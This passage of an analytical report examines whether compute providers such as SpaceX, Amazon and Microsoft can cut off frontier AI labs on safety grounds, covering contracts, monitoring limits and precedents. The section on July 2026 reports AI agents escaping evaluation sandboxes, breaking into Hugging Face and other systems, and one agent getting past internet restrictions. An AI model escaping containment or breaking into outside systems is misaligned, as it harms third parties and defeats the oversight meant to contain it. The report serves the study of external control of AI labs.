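| Broadcom | 32.2 | 31% | Google TPUs |
| Google | 16.5 | 16% | Google TPUs |
| Amazon | 11.0 | 11% | Amazon Trainium |
| Microsoft | 6.7 | 6% | Nvidia |

These figures are rough guides to capacity. The three clouds' figures are minimums, so Anthropic may spend more with them. Smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda would add perhaps $13 billion a year. Most of the capacity isn't running yet, and SpaceX probably received about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

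Anthropic depends most heavily on SpaceX, which can withdraw more easily than any other supplier because it will soon be able to end their contracts at short notice without giving a safety reason.

A lab that lost one supplier could choose which work to drop. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic lost 11 per cent of its capacity, it could keep serving every customer by cutting training, research and internal use by about 15 per cent. If it lost 36 per cent, it would have to cut them in half. Its revenue might hold up for months while its next model fell behind competitors' models.

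This calculation assumes Anthropic can move any work to any chip, which is only partly true. The work it chose to drop could also include its safety research.

Replacing the capacity would be slow. Anthropic usually buys 12 to 18 months ahead, and says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". It can sometimes buy a lot of capacity on short notice, as it did in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion worth. But short-term capacity typically costs more per unit, and that purchase was probably possible only because SpaceX had already built a data centre for its own models and was willing to share it. Other providers might also be reluctant to take a lab that had been cut off for unsafe conduct.

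### Moving between kinds of chips

Anthropic uses Nvidia and AMD chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. This gives it more alternatives when a supplier fails, but moving a model from one type of chip to another takes work.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers that is fairly simple to copy to another data centre. Making the model run well on a different kind of chip is harder. Programmers write the most heavily used parts of the code specially for each kind of chip. Nvidia's chips use its own programming system, CUDA, while TPUs and Trainium each have a different compiler, the program that turns the model's code into instructions for the chip. The chips also differ in how much memory they have and how they connect to one another, so engineers have to divide the model among them in a new way and then check that it still gives the right answers.

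Technical faults are easy to miss. In September 2025 Anthropic's engineers described a fault in the TPU compiler that sometimes made Claude choose its next word badly. Claude had been running on TPUs for a long time, but the engineers still needed weeks to sort out that fault and two other problems.

Moving work to a different kind of chip is quickest when the lab already runs the same model on it, as Anthropic does for answering users. A half-finished training run is harder to move, because small differences in how chips round numbers can build up over weeks. A lab new to Trainium would probably need months before it could trust the chips with a large run.

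A lab can avoid most of this by moving to a provider with the same chips. OpenAI could move work designed for Nvidia chips from Oracle to Microsoft or CoreWeave without rewriting much code. Anthropic can get TPUs from Google and through Broadcom, and expects other companies to offer them from 2028. Trainium is more restrictive because Amazon designs the chip and rents it out only through its own cloud.

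Standard chips also make customers easier to replace. Oracle could offer the Nvidia machines it runs for OpenAI to almost any other AI company, but Amazon has fewer customers ready to use a large number of Trainium chips. The main such customer besides Anthropic is OpenAI, which agreed in February 2026 to use Trainium as part of its larger contract with Amazon.

### Leasing the chips directly

Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and has partners house them in dedicated data centres. The chips appear to come mainly from Broadcom, which leases TPU equipment to Anthropic on five-year terms. Some of that capacity began running in 2026.

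Leasing chips directly divides the power to cut Anthropic off among several companies. A cloud company owns the chips, runs the software that gives customers access to them, and can usually suspend an account remotely. Broadcom could repossess the chips it leases if Anthropic defaulted, but it doesn't necessarily control what runs on them. The site operator could switch off the power, and the landlord could end the building lease if its terms allowed. All three probably know less than a cloud company about what Anthropic is doing, and would find it harder to judge whether it was dangerous.

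Direct leasing still leaves Anthropic dependent on a few suppliers. Broadcom would account for almost a third of the yearly spending in the table, and many of the TPU sites may rely on just a few developers for buildings and power. A landlord with one building and Anthropic as its only tenant would also depend on Anthropic far more than Amazon does, and so would be less likely to cut off a paying customer.

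OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its own chip programme. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips in OpenAI's facilities and partners' data centres by the end of 2029. OpenAI would still need others to make the chips and supply electricity. But a provider hosting them could no longer threaten to give the same machines to a competitor, because they would either belong to OpenAI or suit only its software. The Stargate joint project gives OpenAI less independence, because Oracle runs the computing capacity at its main site.

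### Three providers and their labs

The table compares the largest known relationships. The last row shows each provider's known contract as a share of the $688 billion OpenAI has promised to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, or of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in total commitments.

| | Oracle and OpenAI | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's yearly revenue from the lab | About $60 billion once delivered | About $40 billion at the latest rate | At least $11 billion on average |
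| Provider's stake in the lab | None known | About a quarter | About 9% |
| Provider's share of the lab's commitments | 44% | 36% | 12% |

Oracle and OpenAI could do each other serious damage, though much of it would come only as their deal grows. If Oracle stopped service today, it would lose only a small part of the $60 billion a year it hopes to earn from OpenAI, but it would be left with debts, long leases and gigawatt-scale sites that only a few companies are big enough to rent. OpenAI would lose whatever capacity Oracle has delivered and most of its planned growth. It would still have Microsoft and Amazon as suppliers, while Oracle has no other known customer of OpenAI's size. In two years, a cut-off would hurt OpenAI more because more of the machines will be running, but Oracle will also have borrowed more to build them.

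Microsoft is in a much better position. It would remain very profitable without OpenAI's payments, and it could probably put OpenAI's machines to use quickly, since it is already short of chips and rents them from other companies. A cut-off would hurt OpenAI much more. Close to half of its costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, although that share should fall as capacity from Oracle and Amazon arrives. Microsoft's main reason to avoid a cut-off is its stake in OpenAI. If a cut-off reduced OpenAI's value by a third, Microsoft would lose about $45 billion on paper, more than a year of payments from OpenAI at the latest rate. Microsoft could survive that loss, as it made $36.6 billion of profit in a single quarter.

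Amazon has less rental income at stake, and Anthropic has several other suppliers. Anthropic's minimum payments average about 7 per cent of AWS's annual revenue at its March 2026 rate. If Anthropic had a large training run on Trainium, a cut-off by Amazon would do more harm than its 12 per cent share suggests, because Anthropic couldn't simply move the run to another company's Trainium chips. Anthropic would also lose some sales if Amazon stopped reselling its models at the same time, but it could probably keep serving most customers from Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. Amazon could afford to cut Anthropic off, but Anthropic may be able to withstand it, particularly once more of the chips it leases directly are running.

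## Whether contracts allow a provider to stop service on safety grounds

A provider that can afford to cut off a lab still needs a contractual right to do so, or the lab could claim damages that cancel out any gain. The large clouds' standard terms give them broad powers to suspend customers, but those powers are much better suited to stopping an AI system that is already doing harm than one that might do harm. Frontier labs negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret. The contract with the most public detail is between SpaceX and Anthropic, and from early 2027 either company can end it without giving a reason.

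### The clouds' standard terms

A business that opens an ordinary account with a large cloud provider accepts a standard agreement and an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. The table summarises the suspension terms in force in 2025.

| Provider | Main grounds for suspension | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Any breach of the agreement, a security risk to AWS or others, or use that could create legal liability for AWS or others | Suspension can start as soon as AWS notifies the customer |
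| Microsoft Azure | Breach of the use policy, which bans unlawful use, break-ins and malware | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once |
| Google Cloud | Breach of the use policy, or a threat to Google's network or other customers | 24 hours to correct a breach, none for a threat |
| Oracle | Illegal use, a significant threat to the service, or breach of the use policy, which bans injuring people or damaging property | Advance notice where practicable |

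In every case, the provider makes the initial decision about whether a customer has broken the rules. Oracle, for instance, can suspend a customer it believes has broken them, without proving it first. A lab that disagreed would have to contest the suspension while cut off from the service.

Ending the whole agreement usually takes longer. All four companies generally give a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach, although AWS can terminate immediately for any reason that would justify a suspension. AWS and Google can also end the standard agreement without cause on 30 days' notice.

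A provider that suspends a customer by mistake owes fairly little under these terms. The four companies limit their liability to roughly the last 12 months' fees and exclude lost profits. For a lab that pays $11 billion a year, the limit would be high, but much of its loss from a delayed model would be lost profit, which it could not claim.

Under the AWS and Oracle terms, the customer also has to keep paying during a suspension. In the earlier example, a week's suspension cost the provider $38 million. Under such a clause it would cost the provider nothing, so even one that depended heavily on the lab could afford a short suspension. But a lab would surely refuse to pay for a suspension it thought was unjustified, and a big enough customer could probably get the clause removed from its contract.

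The harder problem is that dangerous AI development may not break the rules. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers would violate all four policies, but a lab that trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards might not violate any, because training is usually legal and does not itself involve attacking anyone or disrupting other customers.

Some of the contract terms on physical harm are poorly suited to dangerous AI systems. Microsoft restricts uses in which a failure of its service could kill or seriously injure someone. That makes sense for hospital equipment, but a dangerous AI system could cause harm while Azure was working normally. Google's restriction on high-risk activities is more relevant because it covers harm from using the service as well as from its failure. Google would still have to argue that it could reasonably expect the harm, and experts disagree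 about that for most new models.

AWS has the most freedom to act on a risk, because it can suspend a use that merely "could" create liability for itself or anyone else. A government warning about a particular model would make it much easier for AWS to argue that using the model could create such liability.

### Contracts with individual labs

A negotiated contract can override any of these terms. Anthropic would be unlikely to promise Amazon $110 billion over a decade if Amazon could end the contract on 30 days' notice. Infobae describes Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft as mostly non-cancellable except for serious breaches, so the three providers, like Anthropic, have probably given up the right to cancel without a reason.

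Cloud providers may well have kept some power to suspend service in their contracts with the labs. They need it to protect other customers from a hacked account, for example, and a lab has little reason to object to that. The lab would more likely ask for longer notice, or for a promise to switch off only the machines involved. Neither the cloud providers nor the labs have published these clauses.

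CoreWeave has disclosed somewhat more about its contracts. Its public terms, like those of the large clouds, tie suspension to an acceptable use policy. It also filed master service agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) around the time of its 2025 share listing. A master service agreement sets the general rules between two companies, and separate orders fix the chips, prices and dates.

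CoreWeave removed prices and other sensitive details from the public copies. SEC rules allow this only for terms that are immaterial to investors and that the company treats as confidential. The redactions are therefore unlikely to hide a special right to cut off a customer worth billions of dollars, since such a right would be hard to call immaterial.

### The agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic

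SpaceX and Anthropic made their deal in May 2026, when Anthropic was short of computing capacity and SpaceX had built more than its Grok models needed. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Axios also cites a report that SpaceX's AI business was using only 11 per cent of its chips' potential.

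The chips were already in place, so renting them out cost SpaceX little. An analyst quoted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) expected the original, smaller deal to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, presented the deal partly as a judgement about safety. He wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude, their AI model, was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity" (posts quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

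Musk and the two companies have since described the terms in several ways.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Musk on X | SpaceX can take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity |
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029; either side can end it on 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk on X | A 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice to cancel after that |
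| October and November | Anthropic's prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029; fixed periods to January and March 2027, then 90 days' notice by either side |
| 18 November | Musk at a conference | He would end the contracts if Anthropic did something terrible for the world |

The two accounts from late May differ on when notice could be given, but both put Anthropic's commitment far below the nearly $45 billion in the headlines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* describes an initial three months followed by 90 days' notice, which would have committed Anthropic to at most $7.5 billion over six months. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, took the prospectus to mean that either side could give notice from the day of signing, which would halve the commitment to about $3.8 billion.

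The companies changed the terms several times between May and October, adding capacity and longer fixed periods. Anthropic's prospectus gives only the months in which those periods end. Depending on the exact days, SpaceX could be out of one agreement between the start of April and the start of May 2027, and out of the other between the end of May and the end of June.

### Whether the safety clause exists

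No published account of either company's filings mentions a right to reclaim capacity because of harm. The passage on Anthropic in SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quotes, gives the price, the dates and the 90-day exit. Roytburg notes that the press release also omitted the safety condition, and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it.

The contract could settle whether SpaceX can stop service on safety grounds, but SpaceX didn't file it. On 29 May the SEC asked the company what consideration it had given to filing it. Under SEC rules, a company can keep an ordinary business contract private unless the company is "substantially dependent" on it. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the contract was worth about $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion.

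According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' filings, SpaceX's reply in June relied on the 90-day exit. By October, Anthropic's filing showed payments of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and said that notice could not be given before January 2027. The two companies had amended the agreements in between, so the difference doesn't prove that SpaceX misled the regulator. But SpaceX's argument for secrecy looks much weaker under the new terms, particularly now that one customer, reportedly Anthropic, supplies a third of its revenue.

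Musk's later remarks suggest there is no separate safety clause. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, he called the contracts short-term deals that either side could end. He then said he would "obviously" end them if he felt Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. The simplest explanation is that in May he was describing the ordinary right to end the contracts and one reason he might use it.

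Anthropic's duties to investors support the same conclusion. A company selling shares has to warn buyers of serious business risks, and a clause that let Anthropic's biggest current supplier stop service at once, on grounds as vague as harm to humanity, would be such a risk.

If no such clause exists, SpaceX currently has less freedom than Musk has implied in his posts. If he decided in December 2026 that Claude was harming humanity, SpaceX couldn't give notice on either agreement until January at the earliest. To stop service sooner, it would need a breach by Anthropic, an undisclosed suspension clause, or Anthropic's consent.

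### A right to leave for any reason

A right to end the contract for any reason restricts the provider less than a right that depends on safety. Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can give notice without proving that Claude did anything wrong, and it owes Anthropic no damages for ending the contract. If SpaceX relied on a clause about harm to humanity, Anthropic could dispute whether Claude had caused the harm, whether the harm was serious enough, and what "harm to humanity" means.

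A safety clause could avoid most of those arguments by letting the provider decide when it applies. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what harms humanity, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. If the contract leaves the decision entirely to Musk, he could use the clause almost as freely as the general exit.

However, the general exit takes 90 days, during which Anthropic would keep the machines and pay about $9.3 billion for them at the full rate. It could use that time to finish a training run or copy its models to another provider. If one of Anthropic's AI agents were attacking other companies' computers, SpaceX would need to act within hours. According to Reuters, Musk has also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX wants the capacity back, which suggests a gradual withdrawal rather than an emergency stop.

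A provider that took safety seriously would want both the 90-day exit and a power to suspend service immediately for a few specified acts. Immediate suspension would work better in an emergency. The exit would suit a case where a lab's whole approach had become reckless but no single act was bad enough to count as a breach.

Neither kind of right requires SpaceX to act or penalises it for not acting. A free exit removes the risk of a claim for damages, but SpaceX would still lose about $37 billion a year in rent until it found another use for the chips.

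Musk may be more willing than most executives to accept that loss. Roytburg quotes Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, who remembers Musk as one of the most vocal people warning that AI could threaten humanity. But Musk's opinion of Anthropic changes. IBTimes UK reports that in February he called its AI "misanthropic and evil" and accused it of hating several groups of people. Three months later he rented the company a data centre.

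Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, saw an 80 per cent chance that the deal would still exist in two years. Most of his doubt came from Musk's history of changing his mind. So Anthropic has reason to believe that Musk might end the deal, but it can't adjust its conduct to prevent this if it can't predict what would make him do it. It might instead try to stay on good terms with Musk, which wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

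Outsiders might not learn his real reason either. SpaceX would have to report the end of such an important contract to the SEC promptly but, as Cape Fear Advisors observe, it could say it needed the capacity itself. The notice period would be 90 days whether the reason was safety or commercial.

### Using the exit to raise the price

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, argued on the podcast *All-In* in November 2026 that the exit right was valuable mainly because it would let SpaceX charge more. If computing capacity became scarce, he said, SpaceX could cancel the agreements and offer Anthropic new ones at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his argument and Musk's reply.

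Palihapitiya expected scarcity because of that month's American elections. He thought newly elected Democratic governors might withdraw tax breaks for data centres and slow construction, which would put companies that already had data centres in a much stronger position. The incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centres.

Musk replied that both companies have the right. If capacity became plentiful and cheap, he said, Anthropic could leave or demand a discount and SpaceX's revenue would fall, and neither company should complain about the outcome of its bet.

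He is right about the contract, but the bet may favour SpaceX in early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that SpaceX can first exit about nine months before Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of its $213.8 billion of conditional capacity. Anthropic also has firmer orders, but replacing SpaceX would be difficult until some of that capacity arrives during 2027.

The higher end of Palihapitiya's range looks unrealistic, though. Double the full rent would be $74 billion a year, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October, and triple would be $112 billion, well above that revenue. Anthropic is growing quickly and might be able to afford double by the summer, but it would probably give up some of the capacity first.

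SpaceX would then have to find other customers for one of the largest blocks of AI chips in the world. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that new capacity was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices, according to IBTimes UK, so demand was strong. But SpaceX couldn't be sure that new customers would pay double, or how long the chips would sit idle, and Anthropic could use that uncertainty to bargain.

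The repricing argument matters for safety because SpaceX could use the same right to threaten a higher price or to threaten to stop an unsafe training run. Doubling the rent would bring SpaceX another $37 billion a year, while stopping the run would bring it no revenue. If SpaceX gave notice and cited safety, Anthropic would have good reason to expect a new price to follow. Anthropic would also have no promise that it could keep the capacity at the old price if it gave up the training run.

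Anthropic's contracts with the three large clouds are better in this respect, because a provider that can stop service only for a breach can't easily use safety as an excuse to raise the price. The lab also knows that it will keep access to the machines if it follows the rules. But the provider can do nothing about a danger that the rules don't cover.

### What a provider can see

A provider can't act on a danger it doesn't know about, and it learns surprisingly little about what its customers do with its machines.

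It knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. It can also measure the electricity they draw and how much data moves between them and to the outside world. These figures say a good deal about the size of a training run. Suppose 100,000 chips run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the lab gets 40 per cent of that in practice, the total is

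100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ calculations

which is enough to train a very large model.

A provider can also often tell whether chips are training a model or answering users. In a big training run, thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange huge amounts of data with one another, but send little to the outside world. When chips are answering users, the load rises and falls with the time of day, and many small messages go in and out. The distinction has become less clear because labs now train models partly by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, which from the outside looks much like ordinary use.

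The provider can't tell from any of this whether the model is dangerous. Two runs of the same size would give the same reading on the power meter, even if one produced a harmless model and the other produced a model that helps people build weapons. To tell the difference, the provider would have to look at the training data, the model or its answers, which a lab most wants to keep secret.

Cloud providers' standard terms mostly forbid them to look at customers' content. Amazon promises not to access it except to run the service or comply with the law, and Google and Microsoft make similar promises. Amazon has also told customers that its staff have no technical means of reading content on its current type of server. A provider that rents out whole machines, as CoreWeave does, mainly sees whether the hardware is working properly. Many newer AI chips can also encrypt the data they are processing,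 so that even the data center's owner can't read it.

Labs have an extra reason to insist on secrecy when the provider is also a competitor, as SpaceX, Google and Amazon are to Anthropic. These companies would find it especially hard to get a right to inspect Anthropic's training runs for safety, because inspections could also show them how Anthropic trains its models.

A provider is more likely to notice harm that reaches outside its network. If an AI agent attacks other computers, the provider may see unusual traffic, or the victims may trace the attack to the provider's IP addresses and complain. The provider also sees more when it resells a lab's model through its own service, because it can automatically check its customers' requests for signs of misuse. Those checks don't cover what the lab does with unreleased models on the machines it rents, where the most capable systems run first.

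Even the labs miss a lot of misuse. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is roughly $2 billion, though many of the violations may not have involved dangerous uses. Anthropic can see far more of what those customers do than SpaceX or Amazon can.

Musk's own check on Anthropic was to meet its staff, and he signed the lease after forming a good impression. The check involved no monitoring. It may have been a sensible start, but SpaceX can't learn from a meeting in the spring what a model trained in the autumn will do.

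A contract could let a provider suspend service if an outside evaluator found a serious danger, so the provider would not need to see the lab's secrets itself. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal tools and systems, though Anthropic can withhold specified confidential information. Neither SpaceX nor the large clouds have announced a contract with Anthropic that allows suspension based on an outside evaluator's findings.

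## What providers have done when a customer's conduct was in question

The large clouds' standard terms all forbid customers from breaking into other companies' computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents did so, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also got into outside companies' systems during evaluations. No compute provider is known to have suspended any of these labs over the break-ins, threatened to do so, or publicly questioned the lab's conduct. Providers have cut off other customers, including the social network Parler and a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but those customers brought in a tiny share of their providers' revenue.

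### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment without open internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models used a lot of computing power and got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

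The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. To stop the attack, a provider would have had to find out who was responsible at least a week before OpenAI did. By the time the public knew, cutting off service could only have been a punishment or a precaution against another attack.

The only compute provider known to have commented was Modal Labs, which rents out machines for running code. The agents had also got into a testing environment on its cloud. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed they had hacked one of its customers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him defending Modal's security. He said the customer had left an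 interface open, so anyone on the internet could run code there, and that "Modal's platform wasn't compromised". Modal was hosting a victim, so the most it could do was close the hacked environment. The models presumably ran on machines that OpenAI rents from much larger providers, though it isn't publicly known which.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, at first praised OpenAI for its collaboration. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 27 July he wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither. OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $100 million every day in the September quarter. Neither demand would have restricted OpenAI's access to chips.

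The labs paused some of their own work. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

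Some providers sold the labs more capacity during these months. CoreWeave named OpenAI among the existing customers that bought more in the September quarter. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic also grew, although Musk had claimed in May that he could take the capacity back if Claude harmed humanity. In November he mockingly warned that Anthropic could create the superintelligence it fears, IBTimes UK reported. That warning was about what Anthropic might build, and SpaceX kept renting capacity to it.

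Providers may have complained in private, since neither side would gain much from a public argument. They may also have been satisfied with the pauses. In the two-step game, the provider has to choose only if the lab proceeds with something unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped at least some of the work that had gone wrong, so their providers may never have faced that choice. A provider's private threat could have brought about the pauses, but there is no sign of one, and the labs had plenty of other reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and new regulation.

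### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government pressured Anthropic's providers because it thought Anthropic's safeguards were too strict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to CBS News.

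Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have stopped them renting Anthropic the machines it needs to train and run Claude. Defense One (2026) quotes Adam Conner, of the think tank Center for American Progress, who called this "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia would also have to sell their shares in Anthropic.

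At first, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia did not reply to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) requests for comment. On 4 March Anthropic received a formal letter designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying. The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department.

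By 6 March all three clouds had said they would keep offering Claude for non-defence work. Microsoft's lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that the company could also keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects, according to a statement to CNN carried by KQ2. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google's spokesperson took the same view. The Decoder notes that the assurances came from spokespeople and that none of the three companies had published a statement. There is no known report that any of them restricted the chips it rented to Anthropic.

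Amazon acted on the part of the designation that clearly applied. On 10 March a spokesperson said AWS was helping customers move their Department of War work from Claude to other models on its cloud (Lamba, 2026, *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*). This probably cost Amazon little, because the customers stayed on AWS and only changed models.

Microsoft went further and took Anthropic's side in court. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the next day Microsoft (2026) submitted a proposed brief asking the judge to put the designation on hold for existing contracts. Microsoft called itself "directly impacted" because it builds Claude into products it sells to the military and other customers. It complained that the department had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time. They would have to find every affected product, rebuild some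 and perhaps renegotiate their contracts. Microsoft also agreed with Anthropic that AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control.

The brief is about Microsoft's products, not Anthropic's payments for cloud computing. Microsoft therefore also depended on Anthropic as a supplier. A cloud company that has built a lab's model into its own software has more to lose from cutting the lab off, because it could lose part of that software as well as a customer in a dispute.

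The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had much less to lose by dropping Claude. According to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), Lockheed said it would follow the government's direction and look for other models, and that it did not depend on any single model supplier. But Lockheed also gets most of its revenue from the US government, which would probably have been reason enough to comply.

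The clouds had a financial motive to protect Anthropic. Amazon already owned shares in it, and in April the two companies finalised their $110 billion agreement, Hindustan Times reports. But the clouds' narrow reading also fitted the formal letter as Anthropic described it, so even a provider with no stake in Anthropic would have had little legal reason to stop serving it.

Hegseth's wider threat still had some effect. Microsoft told the court that working with Anthropic now carried new risks and costs even where the rules allowed it, partly because the government might later ban all commercial dealings with the company. A provider with weaker finances or more military business might have stopped serving Anthropic before any such ban.

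### The June export-control order

Three months later the government did object to Anthropic's models on security grounds. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around the models' safeguards.

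The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls applied both in the US and abroad, and covered both direct use and access through other software. A business could therefore have violated them unintentionally if its software passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

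Amazon, Google and Microsoft have issued no known public notice about what they did with the two models. Their customers presumably lost access along with everyone else. Amazon probably had to do some of the work of removing them itself, because Bedrock, its service for reselling models, runs them in accounts that the models' developers can't access. If so, Amazon withdrew a product it was earning money from, but it did so with Anthropic's agreement and under a government order, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if Anthropic objected.

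The order left Anthropic with its chips. Anthropic kept selling its other models and could reassign the machines that had been running Fable 5.

The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, less than three weeks after imposing them. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never explained the controls. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had reworked the models' safeguards by the time it restored access.

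### Two customers that lost service

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon's cloud, AWS. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores. On the evening of 9 January, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the company's account just before midnight the next day, about 30 hours later. AWS said that over the previous weeks it had alerted Parler to 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material.

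Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. It also claimed that AWS had treated Twitter, a bigger customer with similar posts, more leniently. AWS replied that it did not host Twitter's feed, so it had nothing to suspend. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore service. She found that Parler had offered little evidence of favouritism, and that the contract appeared to let AWS suspend a customer in breach without waiting 30 days. Parler returned with a smaller host in mid-February, after about five weeks offline.

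Parler reportedly paid AWS about $300,000 a month. At that rate, a year of payments would have been less than 0.01 per cent of AWS's 2020 revenue of $45.4 billion.

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft started a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

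A review published that May had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking Microsoft's terms. The second review did not look at the unit's stored data either, because that would have broken Microsoft's privacy commitments. Microsoft relied on its business records, such as how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. These records helped only after journalists had given Microsoft a reason to check them. A provider might similarly notice a suspicious training run after a leak or a warning from the lab's staff.

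The unit reportedly moved its recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August report, well before Microsoft cut off its services, and planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision may therefore not have stopped the surveillance.

Microsoft has not published what the unit paid. Leaked documents reported earlier in 2025 described about $10 million of engineering support for the Israeli military. Even if the unit paid ten times that every year, it would have accounted for less than 0.04 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue of about $282 billion. Microsoft disabled only part of the service and kept the ministry as a customer for other services, including cybersecurity.

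### Refusing OpenAI more capacity

Microsoft has also turned down a lot of business from OpenAI, though for financial reasons. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years, but by 2024 OpenAI wanted more chips than Microsoft was willing to supply. In June 2024 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could use some of Oracle's machines. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with a right of first refusal, which let it choose whether to provide new capacity before OpenAI could go elsewhere. Microsoft let other companies provide much of that capacity.

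Microsoft dropped several data-centre projects in early 2025, and analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen linked some of the cancellations to its decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he hadn't wanted the company to become a host with one enormous customer. So he limited Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI before it grew too large.

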